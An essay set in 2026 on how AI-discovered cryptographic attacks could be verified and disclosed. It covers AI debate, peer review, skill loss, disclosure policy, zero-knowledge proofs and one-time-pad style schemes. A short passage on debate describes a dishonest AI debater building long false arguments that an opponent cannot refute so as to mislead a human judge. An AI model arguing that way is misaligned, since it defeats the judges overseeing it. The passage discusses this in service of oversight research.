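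A person can instead pick one of the networks in secret, renumber its points at random, and ask the machine which network it came from. If the networks differ in more than their numbering, a powerful enough machine always answers correctly. If they differ only in numbering, the renumbered copy doesn't show which one was picked, so the machine can only guess. It has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly twenty times in a row. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published this test in 1986. Such exchanges are called *interactive proofs*. In 1990 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, completed a proof that they can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

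The network test is encouraging because it shows that something does not exist. In principle, a similar exchange could establish a limited claim about a cipher, such as that no program shorter than a thousand bytes, using a modest amount of memory, can recover its keys. But interactive proofs help people check computations that a machine has done, and no machine can do the computation that would settle whether a cipher is secure. Even for the limited claim, a machine would have to examine about 2^8000 programs to answer the questions correctly, which is far too many, and nobody knows a general shortcut. If a machine found a shortcut for one cipher, it could write it out as an ordinary proof for Lean to check.

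### Two machines and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one of them presents a calculation with a million steps. Its opponent says the error is in the second half, then in the first half of that, and so on. After about twenty rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check it without reading the rest. In theory, if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge can reach the right answer on many more questions than she could with a single adviser.

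Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge answers to questions about a story they couldn't read. When two human debaters who had read it argued for different answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, the judges were right 74% of the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

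Those judges lacked information that the debaters could give them by quoting the story. A cryptographer judging an attack on AES can read everything and may still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation when they tested weak language models as judges on several kinds of question. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser in every task. They also did better with debate than alone when they couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed in tasks such as mathematics and logic, where they had all the information.

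Debates can also fail when an argument is too tangled. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that the opponent knew was wrong but couldn't refute, because the opponent couldn't find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical conditions. It is unknown whether arguments about ciphers meet those conditions.

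Even a debate without this problem could not show that a cipher is secure, because the defending debater can refute each proposed attack but can't rule out others. If a working attack exists but neither debater knows it, the judge will see every proposed attack refuted and will probably decide that the cipher is secure. That verdict is no stronger evidence of security than any other failed search for an attack. Debate seems better suited to a claim such as the operation count in the attack on 7-round AES, where any error is in a particular step that an opponent can point to.

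### More papers than reviewers

People still have to judge the debates, investigate the objections and decide what to publish. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the field's main conferences and its preprint archive. The archive lists 2,100 papers in *All papers in 2024*, 2,337 in *All papers in 2025* and, by 28 October, 2,668 in *All papers in 2026*. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 3,200, or 38% more than in 2025. IACR's *Panel Discussion on Publications* describes earlier growth as a doubling every 15 years, or slightly less than 5% a year.

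The archive's figures exclude papers that its editors rejected. According to minutes from IACR (2025), the editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions that October because AI had produced them. Such papers were becoming harder to recognise at a glance, so screening took longer. The board concluded that rules on a paper's quality would be easier to enforce than rules on its origin.

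Peer review in cryptography was already strained. Abdalla (2025), then IACR's president, told members that Crypto had received a record number of submissions. The survey he presented put the total for IACR's three general conferences, including Crypto, at more than 1,500 a year. The reviewers are volunteers, and they often see the same work again; 43% of the papers that Eurocrypt rejected in 2024 were resubmitted straight to Crypto. In April 2025, according to IACR (2025), board members discussed papers whose essential proofs were in supplements too long for reviewers to check. Most accepted papers get no further peer review.

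AI review therefore has to improve on what human reviewers actually do, and they often don't check every proof. SIGOPS's *The role of LLMs in academic reviewing* argues that reviewing in computer systems research is now mostly a sanity check, and that language models could revive the goal of verifying that papers are correct. This is a good argument for using models to look for errors. But Wilder, in *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, worries that researchers would start writing to suit a few similar models.

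In 2026 cryptographers began a discussion called "IACR in the Age of AI" on the association's forum. An applied cryptographer who mentioned it in a comment on Cryptography Engineering was worried about the number of good papers as well as bad ones. A useful paper often combines two known protocols and proves the result secure, which takes skill and care but few new ideas. If a model can write such a paper in a few hours, conferences will receive far more of them than people can review. The commenter hoped that machine-checkable proofs would become the default, but wanted people to remain involved in reviewing.

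Research on language processing shows how quickly submissions can outgrow the supply of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose 62%, from 10,518 in the January cycle to 17,087 in the May cycle, while the number of reviewers rose 23%. The organisers responded by requiring authors to review more papers, which adds reviews but not experts. Adding reviewers would be even harder in cryptography, since some branches have only a few hundred specialists and training a new one takes years.

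Overloaded reviewers may also start from the AI system's verdict, so their judgment is no longer independent of it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

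### Whether people lose the skill

Relying on machines may also weaken people's ability to check without them. The most direct evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the system before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

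Pilots lose some skills faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Cryptanalysis is closer to these mental tasks than to hand-flying.

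Beginners may never develop the skill. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Cryptographers typically learn by breaking weak schemes, and models can now do many of those exercises for them.

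None of these studies involved cryptographers. A colonoscopy takes minutes and depends on noticing things in a moving image, while a cryptanalyst may work on one cipher for months. The programmers' quiz came soon after a short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career. The evidence makes a loss of skill in cryptography plausible but is little help in estimating how large it would be.

### The case that AI will train more checkers

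AI can also make people more skilled. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better and more original decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. Professionals study with these programs but play tournaments without them. The Polish doctors used AI while they worked, which may be why their performance got worse.

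AI tutoring can also help people learn. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey and found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm but didn't raise exam scores.

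The best sign that more people can learn to check cryptography is that two Anthropic researchers with no background in the field spent a month learning enough to check the attack on 7-round AES. Someone with a good tutor might do it faster. But the physics tutor taught material whose answers its designers already knew. A model that explains its own new attack may pass on a mistake to a beginner, who would have trouble noticing it.

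Even so, people can sometimes learn ideas that only a machine had found. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters, who solved more of the puzzles after studying the program's moves. Cryptographers could similarly turn attacks found by machines into exercises, hiding the solution until students have tried to find it.

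### Keeping reviewers in practice

Reviewers can protect their independence by writing down their own verdict before reading the AI's. They can also do some reviews without AI. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, for a similar reason. Casner's results suggest that cryptographers should practise reasoning, such as finding the weak step in an argument, rather than routine calculation. It is unknown how much either measure would help cryptographers.

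Research associations can reduce wasted effort. Abdalla's survey asked members whether the three general conferences should merge their reviewing, so that a resubmitted paper would keep its earlier reviews. The survey also noted a drawback, that authors would lose the chance to get different reviewers, which gives them some protection against a reviewer's mistake. At its October meeting, the IACR board discussed requiring human authors to understand and endorse everything they submit, including the parts a machine wrote. If authors obeyed, every paper would have at least one human reader who understood it, but the rule would be hard to enforce.

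Planting errors would address a different weakness, which is that people miss more problems when problems are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only one scan in a hundred did. Airports therefore insert artificial images of weapons into the scans staff examine. If machine-written proofs become almost always right, their reviewers will face the same difficulty as baggage screeners. A standards body could show its human and machine reviewers the same false steps to learn how often each reviewer misses one and how often they all miss the same one.

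## Who gets to know that a cipher is weak

In late 2026, AI companies had results about cryptography that only a few outside cryptographers and officials had seen, and everyone else had to rely on testimony. Most specialists couldn't check the results because they weren't allowed to see them, though they might have been able to follow the work well enough. This differs from the main argument's prediction that people will stop checking because machine work will be too hard to follow.

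### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic privately sent its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. NPR reports that other researchers learned of the finding after "Lattice Frontier", a mid-November workshop at MIT.

Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) traces how the rumours grew on Scott Aaronson's blog. On 24 November he commented that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. He later added that he was nearly certain only of something much weaker. The next day he wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories had results that would break some of today's cryptography, but he didn't know which results or whether the danger was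 immediate. On 27 November he said he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. He had also heard of more dangerous breaks but had no concrete information about them.

Few of these qualifications were repeated over the Thanksgiving weekend. Elon Musk posted that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA, the version that protects online banking. Metz reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

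Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and many readers took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce a cryptographic break. Weis replied that the group was independent and he had not been hinting at anything. The group had 21 members, including Matthew Green, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. It listed only one statement, marked "forthcoming", and offered advice on how to disclose a break, warn the people affected and plan for replacements.

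MeriTalk reports that two members of Congress asked on Monday for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies. Anthropic published its four papers hours later, and the review group released its first statement the same day. The group advised organisations to keep replacing their public-key schemes, because a quantum computer could break those schemes with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

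Nadim Kobeissi, who had criticised libcrux earlier in the year, was among those who received a draft. The Block reports that he assured the public on Monday that the result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, and asked on Tuesday why this had been left to "random folks like me". According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Toby Murray, a computer security professor at the University of Melbourne, saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long".

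Members of the review group used the two weeks to improve the attack and estimate its cost, so the papers appeared alongside an independent assessment. Yilei Chen's 2024 claim had no such review beforehand, and for eight days nobody knew whether lattice schemes were safe. But Anthropic could have said that no deployed system was at risk while keeping the details private. One argument against doing so is that if a laboratory denied every false rumour, its silence would confirm a true one.

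### Three official statements

On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the US president, issued a joint statement. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

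The agencies were building on Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", which President Trump had signed in June (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). The order requires the most important government systems to use post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Agencies have until 2035 to finish.

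In a separate text that day, the NSA warned the operators of classified and military networks more sharply. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum schemes. It also said they should isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare", in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

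Neither the joint statement nor the NSA's own statement names a scheme, so outsiders can't test what the agencies wrote. A discovery that "impacts the security" of a scheme might let an attacker recover real keys in an afternoon, or it might reduce an attack from 2^128 operations to 2^120. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the government's advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in a post carried by La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* that he had been briefed on something and that it was a big deal, but "No, we can’t give you all the details yet."

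Outsiders had to guess why the NSA was urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The investor Nic Carter suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The NSA wrote of discoveries by several companies, and Prince was still withholding details two days after Anthropic had published. Both facts suggest that there were findings beyond those papers.

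Other clues count against the worst rumour. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA still recommends the lattice standards and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. If somebody had a factoring method whose running time grew with the cube of the key's length, breaking a 3,072-bit key would take only about 3.4 times (1.5³) as long as breaking a 2,048-bit one, so the longer key would add almost no security. The advice makes more sense if the NSA knows of only a modest improvement in factoring, or none. But an agency that wanted to hide a discovery might give the same advice, and the NSA's part in Dual EC is a reason not to treat its public guidance as evidence of what it knows.

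On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also asked organisations to speed up their transition, and said it was urgent to re-evaluate earlier projections given what AI systems can now do. Because the papers and the standards are public, a specialist who thinks NIST is wrong can say where, which no outsider could do for the discoveries that the NSA had in mind.

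### A laboratory that stops looking

OpenAI had reportedly tried to avoid learning such secrets. The news site The Information reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its models on problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". OpenAI has not confirmed the report, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. The company apparently still allowed people with a "need to know" to do this research. Chen asked others to avoid several areas, including lattice cryptography.

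If the report is accurate, fewer people at OpenAI can discover a dangerous attack by accident or leak one. But outsiders also don't learn which schemes withstood the company's attacks, which would have been evidence that those schemes are sound. The restriction applies only to OpenAI, so another laboratory or a hostile government may still find the same weakness.

### The case for keeping an attack private

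Software developers settled a similar dispute years ago. Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a bug tells the developers privately and publishes after they have had time to fix it. The case for treating attacks on cryptography the same way rests on three premises:

1. Publishing an attack helps criminals and hostile governments to use it.
2. The people responsible can repair the damage in the time that secrecy gains.
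3. Those who know the secret will not misuse it or lose it.

Recent experience supports the claim that publication helps attackers, at least when they can run the attack. In October, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the web. The Free Press Journal reports that attempts to exploit the flaws surged and that some organisations took their websites offline. An attack that recovered banking keys could do more harm. But publishing Anthropic's lattice results didn't help criminals, because nobody can run an attack that requires 2^1000 quantum operations.

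Secrecy also protects less when others can make the same discovery. Another company, Wiz, found the PHP flaws independently. If several laboratories have models of similar ability, someone else may already know about an attack that one of them withholds, while the public does not.

Developers fixed the PHP flaws quickly, with emergency patches on 21 October, but replacing a cipher can take 10 to 20 years by NIST's estimate. A weakness would probably not stay secret that long. Rumours of unpublished results had reached Aaronson within eight days of Anthropic sending out its drafts. No repair can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are recording them now. People who knew their scheme was weak could at least stop sending secrets with it.

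Advice that names no scheme may also fail to persuade the people who have to act. Jeffrey Hoffstein, a pioneer of lattice cryptography, told the news agency AFP that he had phoned banks to urge them to switch and got "a big yawn", The Standard reports. A demonstrated break would be harder to ignore. Vague advice could also make matters worse if the undisclosed discovery concerned lattice schemes and people were told to adopt them quickly.

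The weakest part of the case is that it requires trusting the people who know, whose interests differ from the public's. While others were guessing, anyone who knew whether Anthropic's result was harmless could have made money by trading the company's shares. The NSA advises Americans on how to protect their messages, but its job also includes reading other people's. The long secrecy about differential cryptanalysis may have protected American systems, but everyone else kept designing ciphers that the NSA could attack.

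Even if AI companies act honestly, thieves might steal any attacks they have stored. CBS News raises this risk, pointing out that the companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking. Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS that the laboratories had disclosed responsibly but needed to secure their models like national security assets.

A short delay is therefore easy to defend when the attack runs on ordinary computers and somebody is working on a repair, but much harder when no one can run the attack or the repair will take a decade.

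### Proving an attack without revealing it

People can sometimes confirm that an attack exists without learning how it works. The easiest way for an attacker to show this is to break a key that nobody else can. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that in September Weis factored RSA-896, a public challenge number, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors. This is probably the break that Thoughtworks described without naming the key. The two factors prove that he succeeded but reveal almost nothing about how he found them.

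The same list of challenges includes a 2,048-bit number. If a laboratory had cracked RSA at that size, it could have proved this over Thanksgiving by posting the number's two prime factors. Nobody did, but this is weak evidence against the rumour because a laboratory with such a method might have preferred to keep it secret.

This kind of demonstration works only for attacks that someone can run. For others, cryptographers have *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a doubter that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a woman claims to know how to renumber the points of one network, *A*, so that it becomes another, *B*. She can prove it without giving away the renumbering:

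1. She renumbers *A* at random and shows the doubter the result, *C*.
2. The doubter tosses a coin and asks her to show how either *A* or *B* becomes *C*.
3. She reveals that one renumbering and no other.

If she knows how *A* becomes *B*, she can always answer. Otherwise she can prepare for only one of the two questions, so the doubter has a one-in-two chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of bluffing through twenty rounds is about one in a million. The doubter has seen only random renumberings, which he could have made himself, so he still doesn't know how *A* becomes *B*.

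Newer tools can do this for an ordinary computer program, proving that a public program produced a certain output when run on a secret input. Google's quantum researchers and their co-authors used one in March 2026 for *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They had designed circuits, or lists of operations for a quantum computer, to carry out the part of an attack on elliptic curves that takes the most computation. They estimated that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes. They argued that they should withhold the circuits because this weakness is hard to fix, but recognised that figures without supporting data "can appear unscientific".

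Their public program simulated a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the operations and qubits. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in 10^39 of passing. The proof showed that the program had accepted a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and about 2.7 million *Toffoli gates*, the hardest operations to carry out on quantum hardware.

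In April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two bugs in Google's program. The program never checked that the code number for each operation in a circuit was valid, and certain invalid numbers made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, which erased the qubit. A real quantum circuit can't do that, because each of its steps must be reversible. Trail of Bits used both bugs to produce a proof that passed verification for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it.

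Google fixed the bugs, which had not affected its own figures. But before the fix, nobody could have told the forged proof from a genuine one. As with the libcrux specification, the mathematics established that a program had accepted something, and somebody still had to read the program to know what that meant. The proof system also relied on elliptic curves. That is acceptable while no quantum computer can break them, but it would be a poor way to prove the existence of a secret attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers.

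Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published his own versions of Google's secret circuits after 63 days. One needed 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer gates. He used a technique that Google's team had published the previous October. Craig Gidney, who designed the original circuits, concluded, "We should just publish openly." He thought the secrecy had drawn attention to the problem, and that telling people a solution existed had made it easier to find.

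Gidney's experience is a reason not to rely on such proofs to keep an attack secret, but they can still show that an attack is real. For 63 days, outsiders could check a claim they would otherwise have had to take on trust. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of the paper, expects much more secrecy. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes his advice to assume that the best algorithms "will be censored", whether by their discoverers or under government pressure. If he is right, a carefully reviewed zero-knowledge proof may sometimes be the best check the public has.

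### Who should decide

In all these cases, the organisation that found the result decided who would see it. Others could make that decision instead.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | It knows first and can warn suppliers at once | It has shareholders and competitors to consider | Whatever it publishes |
| The government | It can make agencies act and reach every critical industry | Its spies may want to use the attack | Little, if it names no scheme |
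| An independent panel | Its members can judge the mathematics | It can't force a laboratory to share or publish | The panel's reasoning, once published |
| An open forum | Any specialist can look for mistakes | Attackers see the result at the same time | Everything |

The review group is the nearest thing to an independent panel, and its assessment of the lattice attack gave reasons that others could dispute. It has no visible way to enforce its advice. Otto (2026) points out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that, when the group launched, it had not said how it would choose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. Its members serve in a personal capacity, but some have commercial ties. Peikert, for example, is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a cryptocurrency organisation. Such ties are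 hard to avoid in a field this small, and a panel can manage them by declaring them.

An open forum is the best choice for attacks that nobody can run, because publishing them puts no user in danger and they most need expert readers. For a practical break, a panel with a fixed deadline seems safer than leaving the decision to a company or an intelligence agency. The panel should name the scheme as soon as possible, even while it withholds the method. This would tell attackers where to look, but it would also let users stop relying on the scheme. Doubters could then send the laboratory a fresh public key and ask it to recover the private key.

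The laboratory could also publish a hash of its full report on the day it makes the claim. When the report comes out at the deadline, anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the report in the meantime, though not that the attack works.

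## Cryptography a person can check in full

A laboratory may know of an unpublished attack on RSA or ML-KEM, but no attack on the one-time pad exists. The American mathematician Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949, and it takes about half a page. A few other methods have proofs of the same kind. These proofs set no limit on the attacker's computing power or mathematical knowledge, so they would also hold against a machine with far more knowledge than any cryptographer.

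### The one-time pad

The pad grew out of a cipher that Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at AT&T, invented for telegraph messages in 1917. The two sides share a random key *k* that is as long as the message *m*. The sender transmits

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*,

and the recipient combines *c* with *k* to get *m* back.

Suppose an eavesdropper captures *c*, which is *n* bits long. For any message *m* of that length, exactly one key would have produced *c*, namely *m* ⊕ *c*. All keys are equally likely, each with probability 2^-*n*, so the chance of seeing *c* is 2^-*n* whatever the message was. If she gave *m* a probability of P(*m*) beforehand, the standard rule for updating probabilities gives

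P(*m*, given *c*) = P(*m*) × 2^-*n* / 2^-*n* = P(*m*).

Seeing *c* has not changed her estimate for any message, which completes the proof. A six-letter ciphertext decrypts to ATTACK under one key and to DEFEND under another, and she has no reason to prefer either key. If she tried every key, she would only get a list of every possible six-letter message. She does learn that somebody sent a message and how long it was.

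Shannon also showed that the long key is unavoidable. If a scheme had fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker could decrypt *c* under every key, and at least one message would be missing from the results. She could then rule out that message, so she would have learned something from *c*.

### One-time authentication

The pad hides a message but doesn't protect it from changes. If an attacker flips a bit of *c*, the same bit of the decrypted message flips. In the usual computer code for characters, 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, so someone who guesses where the amount is in a payment order can turn $100 into $900 without knowing the key.

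To prevent this, the sender can add a tag. The two sides agree on a public prime number *p* and share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *p* − 1. The message is also a number below *p*, and its tag is

*t* = *a* · *m* + *b* (mod *p*).

For example, if *p* = 11, *a* = 4 and *b* = 9, the tag for the message 3 is 10, the remainder when 4 × 3 + 9 = 21 is divided by 11. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

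A forger who sees the message *m* and tag *t* wants to substitute another message, *m*′, and has to supply a tag *t*′ for it. Exactly *p* pairs of secret numbers fit what she has seen, because every possible *a* goes with one *b*. They are all equally likely. If *t*′ is right as well, subtracting one equation from the other gives

*a* = (*t*′ − *t*) / (*m*′ − *m*) (mod *p*).

The division has exactly one answer because *p* is prime and the messages differ. So only one of the *p* possible pairs makes her tag correct, and she succeeds with probability 1/*p* whatever method she uses. With a prime just above 2^128, her chance is about one in 3 × 10^38.

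To handle a longer message, the sender splits it into blocks, multiplies the first by *a*, the second by *a*², and so on, and adds *b* to the total. An equation of this kind with *L* blocks has at most *L* solutions for *a*, so the forger's chance is at most *L*/*p*. For a one-gigabyte file in 16-byte blocks, this limit is about 2^-102.

### Splitting a secret

In 1979 Adi Shamir used the same equation, that of a straight line, to divide a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3*x* modulo 11 for each person:

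- Person 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Person 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Person 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

If persons 2 and 3 meet, they subtract their shares to find the slope, 5 − 2 = 3. They then go back two steps from person 2's share to find the secret, 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Persons 1 and 2 find the slope from 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and then the secret from 10 − 3 = 7. Persons 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they divide the difference between their shares by 2 and get the same line.

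Person 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the other nine possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits. Because the owner chose the slope at random, knowing this point makes none of the 11 secrets more or less likely. A forger who has seen a single tag is in the same position, since she knows one point on a line and needs another. To require three people instead of two, the owner adds a random multiple of *x*², because it takes three points to determine the resulting curve.

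### What the proofs take for granted

These proofs need little more than school algebra, and most people could follow them with some help. Meeting their conditions is harder. Each key must be random, and the two sides must share it in advance over a channel nobody else can read and use it only once.

If the pad came from Dual EC, anyone who knew *d* could predict it, and Shannon's theorem would not apply. No test of the finished key can establish that it was random. But a person can generate random bits by tossing a coin. At one toss every four seconds, 256 tosses would produce the two 128-bit numbers for an authentication tag in about 17 minutes.

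Reusing a key gives an eavesdropper the difference between two messages, as in the attack on Wi-Fi. In early 1942 the Soviet Union printed thousands of pages of its one-time pads twice, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of nearly 3,000 telegrams. Reusing an authentication key is worse because it can reveal the key itself. In the example modulo 11, message 3 has the tag 10 and message 5 has the tag 7. A forger who sees both messages and their tags can calculate *a* = (7 − 10) / (5 − 3) = 4 and then *b* = 9, which lets her compute a valid tag for any message.

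Delivery is awkward, but storage has become cheap. Two friends who meet once and copy a terabyte of random data could each send 50 text messages of 200 bytes every day for more than 100,000 years. Video at a gigabyte an hour would use up the terabyte in 1,000 hours. They would need a separate drive of random data for each additional friend.

Quantum key distribution can supply fresh keys over a distance. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed it in 1984 and received the Turing Award for their work on quantum cryptography in March 2026 (Hunt 2026, *An American physicist and Canadian computer scientist devised a way*). The sender encodes random bits in single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs some of them, and the two sides notice when they compare a sample. They still have to authenticate their discussion of the sample, which they can do with one-time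 tags if they already share a short key. The method therefore extends a secret the two sides already share, but it can't authenticate strangers to each other. Its security also depends on the equipment. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues shone bright light into the detectors of two commercial systems and showed that an eavesdropper could learn the key unnoticed.

### Signatures from a hash function

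A one-time tag convinces only someone who shares the key, so it can't replace the signature on a software update. Signatures that anyone can check need at least one unproved assumption, but that assumption can be modest. Leslie Lamport invented the first such scheme. In his note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010), he recalls that Whitfield Diffie described the problem to him around 1975 and that he proposed a solution immediately.

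For a 256-bit hash function, Lamport's scheme works like this:

1. The signer generates 256 pairs of random numbers, each 256 bits long. These 512 numbers are the private key, which takes up 16 KiB (16,384 bytes).
2. She hashes each number and publishes the 512 results, another 16 KiB, as her public key.
3. To sign a message, she hashes it to get 256 bits. For each bit she reveals one number from the corresponding pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The signature is 256 numbers, or 8 KiB.
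4. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the public key.

Any other message will have a hash that differs from the signed message's hash in at least one bit, unless the forger can find two messages with the same hash. To sign that bit, she needs a number that the signer kept secret, and she has only that number's hash.

The reduction is short. Suppose someone wants to reverse the hash function at a value *y*. He makes a Lamport key but puts *y* in one of its 512 places, chosen at random, and lets the forger ask for one signature. There is an even chance that he can sign without the number that hashes to *y*. If he can, the forgery must reveal at least one of the 256 numbers he hasn't revealed, and the chance that it reveals the one that hashes to *y* is at least 1 in 256. On average, at least one forgery in 512 therefore reverses the hash function, so the proof guarantees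 only nine bits less security than the hash function provides.

Each key can safely sign only one message. The hashes of two messages agree in 128 bits on average, so if a key signs both, a forger learns both numbers for each of the other 128 positions. She can then sign any message whose hash matches in the positions where the first two agree, and finding one takes about 2^128 attempts. A third signature reduces this to 2^64 and a fourth to 2^32, which an ordinary laptop could manage in about an hour.

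Later designs made the scheme smaller and reusable. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* describes hash chains, in which the signer hashes a secret number 256 times and publishes only the last result. If she reveals the value at step 100, a verifier can hash it 156 more times and check that the result matches the published one. One chain can therefore sign a whole byte. A forger could hash the revealed value further to sign a larger byte, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a byte rises. Signing a 256-bit hash this way takes 34 chains and 1,088 bytes.

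To sign many messages, the signer prepares, say, a million one-time keys, hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This last hash, the top of a tree of hashes, is her public key. Each signature includes the 20 neighbouring hashes that connect its one-time key to the top. LMS and XMSS both work this way. Preneel's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists them as standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Their weakness is that the signer must keep track of which keys she has used. If she restores her computer from yesterday's backup, the computer may reuse some keys.

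SLH-DSA removes this requirement. It derives an enormous tree of smaller trees from one short secret and calculates only the parts it needs. The bottom level has at least 2^63 keys, each of which can safely sign a few messages. The signer picks a key unpredictably each time, so she will almost never use one too often, but her signatures are larger.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Messages per key |
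|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 16,384 bytes | 8,192 bytes | 1 |
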